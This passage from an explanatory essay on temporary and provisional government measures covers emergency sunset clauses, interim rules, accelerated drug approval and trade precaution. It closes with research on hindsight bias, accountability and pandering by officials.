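| National emergency, 1976 rules | It continues if the president renews it | A majority of both houses |
| National emergency since *Chadha* | It continues if the president renews it | Two thirds of both houses |

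For opponents, a national emergency is now about as hard to end as a permanent law. In early 2019 both houses voted to end President Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, by 245 to 182 and 59 to 41. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended it. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 for an override, well short of the two thirds needed. Congress can end an emergency early when the president agrees. In April 2023 Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency about a month before he had planned to end it himself.

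The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them within the previous year, and 24 of those 47 were more than ten years old. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Iran. Another six fairly recent entries have no recorded renewal, so the exact number in force is debatable.

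Most of the 47 emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, which a president may have good reasons to keep. But some renewals are hard to explain as responses to an emergency. According to the Brennan Center, in 2014 a president ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency over Iraq but left the emergency in place, and it was still in force in 2026. The yearly deadline seems mainly to end emergencies that no president wants any more, such as one over the 2009 influenza pandemic, which apparently lapsed without a renewal.

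Presidents also have a strong incentive to declare new emergencies. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* reports that the law has never defined an emergency, although declaring one can give a president about 150 legal powers. A newspaper analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review found that presidents had declared about seven emergencies per four-year term since 1981. Trump declared that many in his first month back in office in 2025.

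President Trump used several declared emergencies to impose tariffs, under a 1977 law that lets a president regulate imports during an emergency. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to end the emergency behind his worldwide tariffs. The House avoided a vote by adopting a rule that stopped counting days towards the deadline for holding one. Importers and several states sued, and in February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the 1977 law did not authorise tariffs. The Court did not decide whether the trade deficit, which had existed for decades, was an emergency. Trump ended the tariffs the same day but renewed the trade emergency in March.

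The court removed one use of the emergency but left the emergency in place. Diamond (2026) argues in *One Emergency After Another* that both Congress and the courts must do more to restrain the president. Some members of Congress have proposed bills that would end an emergency after 30 days unless both houses approved it. This would turn the yearly deadline into a real sunset clause, because the president could no longer renew an emergency alone.

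### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, six weeks after the September 2001 attacks. Only one senator voted against it. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. That December, a group of senators blocked the renewal bill, and Congress passed two short extensions before agreeing on new terms in March 2006. It made 14 provisions permanent, set a new expiry date for the other two, and ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the FBI was using some of its powers.

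Congress extended the remaining powers several more times with few changes, including for four years in May 2011. Some senators knew that the government was using one of the powers to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, but secrecy rules prevented them from saying so. The public learned of it in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents to the press. At the next expiry date, in June 2015, the powers lapsed for a day before Congress renewed them in a law that ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the two houses could not agree on a bill.

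The expiry date forced a decision in 2015 but not in 2011, because in 2011 most voters and many legislators did not know what they were renewing. Requiring a larger majority for renewal might have forced a debate earlier. In the House, 67 per cent of those voting supported the 2006 renewal and 62 per cent the one in May 2011. Neither vote would have met Ackerman's final requirement of 80 per cent, though he designed it for short emergencies, not ordinary surveillance law.

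### The Coronavirus Act 2020

Britain's Coronavirus Act, which became law on 25 March 2020, was due to expire after two years. Every six months, the House of Commons also had to vote on whether the Act's temporary provisions should continue. If members voted against this, ministers had to end those provisions within 21 days.

The Commons renewed the temporary provisions of the Coronavirus Act 2020 by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021. A rule requiring a larger majority at each renewal would have made no difference if it had counted only votes cast, because the government won 93 per cent of them in the first vote and 86 per cent in the second. If the rule had counted all 650 members, the first renewal would have had the support of barely half.

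These votes gave members little control over the pandemic rules that affected people most. Ministers had imposed the lockdowns under the 1984 public health law, so rejecting the Coronavirus Act would not have ended them. Members also had to accept or reject the temporary provisions together. One provision let police detain people who might be infectious. In the Act's first year, prosecutors reviewed the charges brought under that provision and found that all of them were wrong. A member who wanted to remove that power in March 2021 also had to vote against practical measures such as remote court hearings.

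The votes may still have had some influence. Ministers had to report every two months on which powers were in force, and they ended a dozen provisions after the first year. But ministers chose which provisions to end, and might have dropped unused powers anyway. By comparison, emergency rules made under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after 30 days, and Parliament can amend them individually.

### Limits on American governors

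Several American states limited their governors' emergency powers after the first year of the pandemic. In Pennsylvania, a governor's disaster declaration lasted 90 days, and he could renew it himself. Both chambers of the legislature voted to end Governor Tom Wolf's Covid-19 declaration in June 2020, but the state's highest court ruled that he could veto their resolution. *Chadha* had created much the same problem for Congress.

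In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters narrowly approved a change to the state constitution under which an emergency declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. A majority in each chamber can also end a declaration sooner without the governor's consent. The legislature ended the Covid-19 declaration within weeks. In August 2021 it also let a declaration about opioid overdoses lapse, more than three years after Governor Wolf first issued it, although people were still dying of overdoses. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether a problem that has lasted for years needs emergency powers or an ordinary law.

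Pennsylvania's amendment also stops a governor from issuing a new declaration on substantially the same facts without the legislature's approval. Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan issued such a declaration in April 2020. When the legislature refused to extend the state's emergency, she ended it and declared a new one the same day. The state's Supreme Court did not rule against her until October.

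A short deadline causes a different problem where the legislature is often out of session. A 2021 law in Kentucky ended many emergency orders after 30 days unless legislators extended them. The legislature meets for only part of the year, and at the time only the governor could call it back. An order could therefore lapse without a vote, even if most legislators supported it.

### Whether renewal leads to review

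An expiry date makes provisional action more attractive only if an unnecessary restriction is unlikely to outlast it. In the earlier example, the chance of that had to be below 2/7. The evidence that expiry dates achieve this is mixed. Britain passed a temporary anti-terrorism law in 1974, two days after the government introduced it, and kept successive versions in force for more than 25 years despite regular votes on renewal. In 2002, the US Congress created a three-year government backstop for terrorism insurance, though Gersen points out that the private market had already begun to recover. Congress had renewed the programme four times by 2019.

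Other temporary laws have ended. Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004 and refused to extend a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services. Gersen had no comprehensive study to draw on, but he found enough examples to reject the claims that Congress renews every temporary law and that it always reconsiders them. The same law may be debated fiercely at one renewal and hardly at all at the next.

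About half the American states passed laws in the 1970s and 1980s that put agencies or regulations through periodic review and ended them unless legislators renewed them. Research on Tennessee found that legislators there did review agencies more. But the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suspected that the reviews had abolished only trivial rules that would have gone anyway. Many states lost interest because the reviews took a lot of work and had uncertain benefits.

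The cases suggest some ways to improve a renewal vote, although none of them tests any one change on its own. A report delivered before the vote can show legislators how officials have used a power. The audits that Congress ordered in 2006 found that the FBI had misused its power to demand records without a judge's approval. But the secrecy around the phone-records programme showed that a report is much more useful if its main findings are public.

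Legislators should also be able to end part of a measure. In 2006 Congress could make some PATRIOT Act powers permanent while keeping an expiry date on others. British MPs did not have that choice when they voted on the Coronavirus Act. The drawback is that legislators could keep the popular powers and remove one that the others depend on.

Naming a reviewer makes someone responsible for collecting the evidence. From 2005 British ministers could restrict terrorism suspects' movements without convicting them, and Parliament voted each year on whether to keep this power. An independent reviewer with access to secret material reported on how ministers had used it. Parliament still renewed the power every year until a new government replaced it in 2011, so better evidence alone did not lead members to refuse. Texas gives its reviewers more influence over the outcome. A commission examines each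 agency before its expiry date and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it, and the agency closes unless the legislature renews it. The state has abolished dozens of agencies this way, though closing an agency in ordinary times is easier than giving up an emergency power while people are still afraid.

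## Acting first and completing the record afterwards

Administrations can also issue a measure at once, without declaring an emergency, and promise to supply the missing consultation, analysis or test results later. Unlike laws with a sunset clause, most of these measures have no fixed end date, so accountability depends largely on who must supply the missing work and what happens if they don't.

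### Rules that bind before anyone comments

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how federal agencies normally make rules that bind the public. An agency that wants every waterworks near a new kind of plant to fit filters, for example, must publish a proposal and invite written comments. After considering the comments, it publishes the final rule with its reasons and its answers to the significant comments. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. Lawyers call this procedure *notice and comment*.

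An agency may skip notice and comment for *good cause* if it finds that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must include this finding and a brief statement of reasons in the rule. The Administrative Procedure Act does not define the three grounds. The GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) reports that agencies tend to use "impracticable" when a statute sets a tight deadline, "unnecessary" for technical corrections, and "contrary to the public interest" in emergencies.

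An agency that claims good cause often issues an *interim final rule*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) describes how the agency publishes the rule, which takes effect immediately, and invites comments at the same time. The agency usually says that it will answer the comments and replace the rule with a final version, but the interim rule is fully binding until then. An agency can use a *direct final rule* for changes that it expects nobody to oppose. Such a rule takes effect after a comment period unless somebody objects.

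Comments are less useful when they come after an agency has issued a rule. If an engineer then shows that a cheaper filter works equally well, the agency can change the rule, but waterworks that have already bought the expensive filter cannot get their money back.

GAO found that from 2003 to 2010 agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules without prior notice. A major rule is roughly one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. Emergencies explained only some of the missing notices. Among 92 major rules for which agencies claimed good cause to skip notice, they cited an emergency for 19, a legal deadline for 36, and a statute that had already dictated the rule's content for 31.

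The GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers a later period but a narrower set of rules.

| | 2003–2010 | January 2013–January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules examined | 123 major rules without prior notice | 116 major interim final rules without prior notice |
| Agency asked for comments | 77 | 115 |
| Agency followed up | 51 of the 77 | 52 of the 116 |

Agencies now nearly always ask for comments, but they published final versions of fewer than half of the later rules. Some of the others may not have needed one, since 30 of the 116 concerned a pandemic loan scheme for small businesses. Interim rules do not seem to have become more common. They made up about 15 per cent of major rules in the earlier period and about 10 per cent in the later one, even with a surge in 2020 and 2021.

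Following up seems to make a difference. Agencies changed 31 of the 51 earlier rules they revisited, mostly in response to comments. They might not have changed the same share of the rules they never revisited, because agencies may be more likely to return to rules they already want to change. One agency received 4,627 comments on its definition of a pre-existing medical condition and published no reply. Officials told GAO that the comments had informed later guidance, but the commenters had no way of knowing that. GAO asked the White House budget office to encourage agencies to reply. The budget office disagreed that guidance on replying would do much good, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

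Other governments also postponed their analysis during the pandemic. The OECD's *Regulatory quality and COVID‑19* reports that many of them shortened or waived impact assessments in 2020, mainly for temporary measures, and recommends reviewing those measures afterwards. The Netherlands shortened or omitted its online consultations, which let it act quickly without a special emergency procedure.

### The 2025 instruction to repeal rules

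In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the good cause exception, where it applies, to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without notice and comment. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* lists ten Supreme Court decisions and argues that enforcing an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. Clark (2025) then explained, in *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, how to check regulations against each decision.

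This argument does not depend on an emergency. If the law really leaves an agency no choice, comments cannot change the result, and agencies have long repealed rules without comment after a court struck them down. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) objects that the instruction lets agencies decide for themselves what a court's reasoning means for a rule the court never considered. Even an agency that is right about the law can often choose between repealing a rule and narrowing it, and comments could help it choose.

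They found that few agencies had used this argument, so courts have rarely had to rule on it. Rulings in related cases have been mixed. In 1982 the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency had to give notice and take comments before rescinding a rule, even one it had adopted improperly. In 2026 the same court excused an agency from explaining a change of position because the court agreed that the law left the agency no discretion. Also in 2026, a lower court struck down parts of a rule on immigration appeals, rejecting the government's claims that those parts concerned only procedure or foreign affairs.

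Another ruling may matter more in practice. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used an interim final rule to delay emission limits for steel mills, then took comments and issued a final rule that December. The appeals court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule in July 2026, saying it "could provide no meaningful relief" even if the EPA had lacked good cause. The mills had five months of delay under a rule whose legality no court would decide. The ruling gives agencies a reason to complete the record, since a final rule can protect them from a lawsuit, but it also removes most of the penalty for skipping notice without good cause.

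It is too early to say how much agencies' behaviour has changed. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, counted 182 rules without prior comment among roughly 600 that six agencies issued in the administration's first six months. That is about 30 per cent, less than GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010, though GAO covered more agencies and the two counts may classify rules differently. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) counted 60 expedited rules in June 2026, including 49 temporary rules and 7 interim final rules. Neither count shows whether the agencies had good reasons.

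### Medicines approved on early evidence

Similarly, drug regulators may let a company sell a medicine now if it supplies the rest of the evidence later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this through two routes other than full approval.

| Route | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Emergency use authorisation | The product may be effective against a serious threat, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available |
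| Accelerated approval | Substantial evidence of an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients |
| Full approval | Substantial evidence of the benefit itself, and of safety |

Before the FDA can authorise a product for emergency use, the health secretary must declare that circumstances justify it. The product need only be one that "may be effective", which is a low standard, but the FDA can ask for stronger evidence. It wanted large trials before it authorised Covid-19 vaccines, and the first one it authorised had been tested in a trial of about 43,000 people. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, on much weaker evidence. It withdrew the authorisation eleven weeks later, when trials suggested that the drug did not help Covid-19 patients.

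Accelerated approval began in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. The standard of proof is the same as for full approval, but the company can prove an effect on a *surrogate endpoint*, an easier measure used in place of the benefit. For example, it may show that a cancer drug shrinks tumours, which takes months, instead of showing that patients live longer, which can take years. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

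Many of these trials are late. In 2022 the health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021, of which 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date, in a few cases by more than five years. Public insurance programmes had spent more than $18 billion over four years on drugs with overdue trials.

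Even a finished trial may not show whether a drug helps patients. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 to full approval, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were unresolved. Only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, so the FDA must have converted at least nine on weaker evidence, such as another surrogate measure.

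Provisional drug approvals can also become entrenched, because withdrawing them can take years when the company defends them. The FDA provisionally approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found no benefit. The FDA proposed to withdraw the drug in 2020, but the company asked for a hearing, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

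Defenders of accelerated approval cite drugs such as imatinib, which greatly improved survival for patients with a form of leukaemia. The FDA approved it in 2001 on early measures of response, and more patients would have died if the agency had waited for the full evidence. This is a good reason to approve drugs early, but it doesn't justify running confirmatory trials years late.

Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and must set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets, by the date of approval. Companies report on progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Requiring the trial to start first is probably the most useful change. Once a drug is on sale, patients are reluctant to join a trial in which they might receive something else, and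 the company has less reason to hurry.

### What governments owe when they block imports

In trade law, a government that imposes a restriction before the evidence is complete is responsible for seeking the rest. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict imports to protect human, animal or plant health, but the SPS Agreement, the treaty on such measures, generally requires them to have enough scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures that meet four conditions.

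1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the information that is available.
3. It seeks the further information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

The first two conditions apply when the government adopts the measure, and the last two for as long as it keeps the measure in place. A government that fails any one of them loses the exception.

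Japan lost a case on the third and fourth conditions in 1999. To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, it required exporters to fumigate their fruit and to test the treatment separately on each variety. The United States argued that a treatment that worked on one variety of apple would work on others. Japan said its requirement was at least a valid provisional measure. The WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for evidence on the main question, whether differences between varieties affected the treatment. It also found that four years without a proper review was too long, because the missing information was fairly easy to collect. A reasonable time would be longer for a problem that takes decades to study.

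In a later case about apples, the Appellate Body held that evidence is "insufficient" only if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. A government therefore cannot rely on Article 5.7 merely because scientists cannot rule out harm.

Article 7 of the European Union's 2002 general food law similarly permits provisional measures when an assessment of the available information identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty remains. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

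That September, an EU court decided how much evidence such a measure needs, in a case that had begun under earlier law. Farmers were adding small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Some scientists feared that this would breed bacteria resistant to related antibiotics used on people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health, but in 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, banned it. Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

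The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities may act before a risk is fully proven, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as circumstances allow, and they may reject their advisers' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight. On the same day, the court upheld a ban on another antibiotic, although the Council had not obtained the committee's opinion on it.

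Under the *Pfizer* judgment, politicians make the final decision and answer for it, but they must explain any disagreement with the scientists. Critics can reasonably doubt how strict this test is, because politicians can choose which parts of an expert report to rely on. The judges checked that the Council's decision had a scientific basis, but did not consider whether they would have made the same decision.

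### The precautionary principle

The court described the ban as an application of the *precautionary principle*, a name used for very different ideas. In its weak form, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments endorsed a version of this in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. The strong form requires a public body to restrict any activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe, even if the evidence of harm is speculative and the restriction is expensive. Article 5.7 and the EU's food law are closer to the weak form, because they permit early action without requiring it.

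The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form is incoherent, because it forbids every option. Under the strong form, the health director in the invented town could neither leave the water on nor shut it off, since either choice might kill people. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people focus on some risks, usually the most vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook others.

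The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the principle should apply the same test to the precaution as to the danger. Suppose the director requires a plausible mechanism and some supporting observations before she counts a harm. Eleven patients and a broken main meet that test. The danger to a hospital without water also meets it, which rules out a simple shutdown, but she could shut off the water and send tankers to the hospital. A vague worry that the shutdown might damage trust in government would not count. This makes the principle usable, but the result now depends heavily on the choice of test, and an official could adjust the test until her preferred measure passes.

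Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, would keep the strong form for a few cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he proposes using the worst-case rule only when nobody can estimate probabilities reliably, the other options could end in disaster, and people care little about gaining more than the rule's choice guarantees. Sunstein accepts something similar for catastrophes. But few real decisions clearly meet all three conditions, and people will disagree about which ones do.

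A third reply is that the principle is a rule about who must produce the evidence. Drug companies have to show that their products work before selling them, and few people think this makes drug approval incoherent. But someone still has to decide how much proof is enough and who bears the harm while the company collects it, and accelerated approval exists because patients objected to bearing that harm.

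### How far courts accept urgency

During the pandemic, American agencies often cited urgency as their reason for issuing rules without public comment. In *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration*, LeClercq examined 51 lower-court decisions from September 2020 to July 2021. Judges ruled against the agency in more than half, often because it had not explained its evidence, reasoning or timing. In December 2020, for instance, a federal judge in California rejected the government's claim that it had good cause to skip public comment on a rule about skilled foreign workers' pay, partly because it had waited about six months before acting. People tend to sue when they expect to win, so a smaller share of all pandemic rules would probably have failed in court.

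The best-known test came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. By law it can issue an *emergency temporary standard* without notice and comment if workers face "grave danger" from a harmful agent or a new hazard and need the standard to protect them. It must then issue a permanent standard within six months. In November 2021 OSHA required employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that each worker was either vaccinated against Covid-19 or wore a mask and was tested weekly. The rule would have covered about 84 million people, and OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months.

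On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court voted six to three to block the standard while lawsuits continued. The majority held that the challengers would probably win, because Congress had let OSHA regulate only workplace dangers, and most people faced Covid-19 everywhere. It would have allowed narrower rules, for example for laboratories that handled the virus. It declined to weigh the estimated lives saved against the cost to employers. The three dissenting judges thought the law's wording plainly covered the virus. They argued that the decision and its consequences belonged to an agency that answers to an elected president, rather than to unaccountable judges. OSHA withdrew the standard within two weeks.

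On the same day, the Court voted five to four to allow an interim final rule requiring vaccination for staff at health facilities that receive certain federal funds. Its challengers saw the two months officials had taken to write it as proof that there was no emergency. The majority accepted the finding of good cause for skipping public comment because the rule had to take effect before the winter influenza season. Urgency thus excused the lack of comment when the judges thought the agency had power over the subject, but it did not persuade them to read OSHA's power more broadly.

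### When the evidence never arrives

| Measure | What is missing | If nobody supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | Answers to comments and a final version | The rule stays in force |
| Emergency workplace standard | A permanent standard within six months | OSHA is in breach of its deadline |
| Emergency use authorisation | Enough evidence for approval | The authorisation ends with the secretary's declaration, or earlier if the FDA revokes it |
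| Accelerated approval | A confirmatory trial | The drug stays on sale until the FDA or the company withdraws it |
| SPS Article 5.7 | More information and a review | The measure breaches the treaty, but another country must bring a case |
| EU food law, Article 7 | A fuller assessment and a review | The measure stays until the authorities end it or a court annuls it |

In most of these cases, the party that must supply the missing evidence benefits from delay. In the meantime, an agency's rule stays in force, a drug company can go on selling its drug, and a government can go on blocking imports. Emergency authorisation is different because a company needs full approval to keep selling its product after the emergency, so it has a reason to finish its trials.

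OSHA's deadline for replacing emergency standards with permanent ones also had some effect. In June 2021 the agency issued a separate emergency standard for health workers. It dropped most of that standard in December because it could not finish the permanent version in time, and it abandoned the permanent version in January 2025. The deadline kept an emergency rule from lasting indefinitely, but it left health workers without most of its protections just as a new wave of infections began.

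In 2003 the EU provisionally banned the use of five growth hormones in cattle until it had more complete scientific information, and the ban was still in force two decades later. The WTO's Appellate Body considered the ban in 2008 but could not decide whether it met the conditions of Article 5.7. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses a dispute can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

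## Judging a decision by what was known at the time

Suppose the invented town's health director estimates from records that there is a 30 per cent chance the water is to blame, and shuts it off because contaminated water could kill people. In seven out of ten such cases, the laboratory will report that the water was clean. A colleague who never opens the records and always leaves the water on will look right in those seven cases. The council has the laboratory result by Thursday, and it may thank the colleague and dismiss the director even if she made the better decision.

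Under process accountability, the council would ask how each of them decided. To judge fairly, its members would have to set aside what they have learned since, which people find very hard.

### Setting the outcome aside

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, though only one of those sentences was true. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

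In one version, students who had read only the account put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those who believed it had happened put it at 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were 21 and 38 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the effect was strongest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely.

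The students also weighed the evidence differently. On a seven-point scale of how much each fact had mattered, those who believed the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution after defeats. Those who believed the Gurkas had won gave it 4.1. An inquiry may similarly pick out the one warning that came true from many that looked alike at the time.

Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and they still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know. Students who knew the outcome also overestimated, by 8.7 points, the probability that uninformed students would have given it.

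FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, as a council must. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest average effect, about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The bias is probably real, but its size varies a good deal.

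Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects people's judgment of a public body's decision. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said it should. They told others that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of this group called the city negligent. Warning people about hindsight made no clear difference.

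People judge a decision more harshly if it ends badly, even when they know the probabilities. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician decides to go ahead with a heart operation that should relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect.

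An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision. If the council cannot find out what the director knew, a weekend of poisonings makes it more likely that she ignored a warning. But Baron and Hershey's participants knew the odds the physician had faced, so they could learn nothing more about his decision from the patient's death. The council will have comparable knowledge only if somebody wrote down on Friday what the director knew.

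### When accountability improves judgement

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experimental research and found that expecting to explain a decision makes people think more carefully only under particular conditions. Before they make up their minds, people must know that they will have to explain the decision to an audience, but they must not know its views. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how they decided than about the result. People who know the audience's opinion tend to adopt it, and those who learn about the audience only after committing themselves put their effort into defending what they did. Accountability can also make judgement worse, because people who expect questions sometimes give weight to irrelevant facts.

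The health director knows on Friday that she will face the council, which helps. But in a small town she probably also knows which members complained about the last shutdown.

Later experiments suggest that process accountability is not always better. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) asked people to make predictions from several clues. Process accountability improved predictions when the clues added up, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Chang and colleagues (2017), a team that included Tetlock, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others forecast. Forecasters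 who answered for both gained some of each benefit.

Forecasters in a tournament answer many questions and soon learn the results, so good and bad luck can even out. The same is true of a national water agency, so its overseers can reasonably judge it by its error rates. Because the town council has only one decision to judge, it must look at how the director made it.

Officials who answer only for their procedure may learn to focus on paperwork. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditors came to check organisations' control systems more than the work itself. A director could complete every form and still ignore the most important fact. This is a good argument against a council that checks only whether she filled in the forms. It has less force if the council asks why she rejected the other options, since she can't answer that by showing that she completed the forms.

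### Deciding with the verdict in mind

Officials who expect to be judged on a decision may change it to get a better verdict. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled this in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). The politician in their model wants good results for the voters but also wants to keep her job, and the voters can't tell how well informed she is. The same reasoning applies to the health director if the council must soon decide whether to reappoint her.

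1. The council thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the water is contaminated. Half of all directors are experts who always know the truth. The rest are ordinary directors, who rely on a quick test that is right 80 per cent of the time.
2. An ordinary director gets a positive test. The water is now 63 per cent likely to be contaminated, so she ought to shut it off.
3. If all directors followed their information, experts would shut off the water in 30 per cent of cases and ordinary directors in 38 per cent, because the quick test raises false alarms. A shutdown therefore lowers the chance that a director is an expert from 50 to 44 per cent, and leaving the water on raises it to 53 per cent.
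4. Any replacement is 50 per cent likely to be an expert. If the council must decide before it learns whether the water was contaminated, it will keep a director who left the water on and replace one who shut it off. The ordinary director can save her job by ignoring her test, which is *pandering*.
5. If the council learns the truth first, it will keep a director who was right. Shutting off the water now gives her a 63 per cent chance of keeping her job and leaving it on gives her 37 per cent, so she follows the test.

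A shrewd council would recognise widespread pandering. If ordinary directors always ignored positive tests, only experts would shut off the water, so a shutdown would signal expertise. In the model's equilibrium, ordinary directors ignore about one positive test in five when the council has no chance of learning the truth in time. A director who cared only about her job would always follow her test only if the council were at least 79 per cent likely to learn the truth in time.

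Canes-Wrone and her colleagues found that politicians did not pander when they were almost certain to win or lose, because their choice would not change the result. They also found that politicians may choose an unpopular option against their own evidence if voters are more likely to discover a mistake in the popular option than in the unpopular one. A director could be similarly tempted to order a shutdown against the evidence if it would hide whether the danger was real.

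Letting a council see the outcome before it judges the director can therefore distort its judgement, but it can also improve her original decision. In the town, the council could get that benefit by waiting for the laboratory's report before voting on her job.

In Andrea Prat's model in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), an employer always gains from seeing the consequences of an expert's decision, because this encourages good work and shows which experts are able. Seeing the decision itself can do harm, because an expert who worries about her reputation may do what people expect of an able expert and ignore private information that points the other way. A government can't hide a water shutdown, but it can choose when to publish the advice behind it.

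Some evidence supports both effects of openness. In 1993 the committee that sets American interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) analysed the transcripts and found signs that, after the change, members with less established reputations prepared better but also conformed more. They concluded that the better preparation probably mattered more.

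Voters who see the consequences of a government's decisions can still give it poor incentives. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Perhaps voters didn't notice the preparation, which received much less money, but a president who wants votes would still have reason to neglect it.

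### The L'Aquila trials

After months of small earthquakes around the Italian city of L'Aquila, a commission of experts met there on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection agency, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. The experts then said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the near future but that they could not rule one out. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people.

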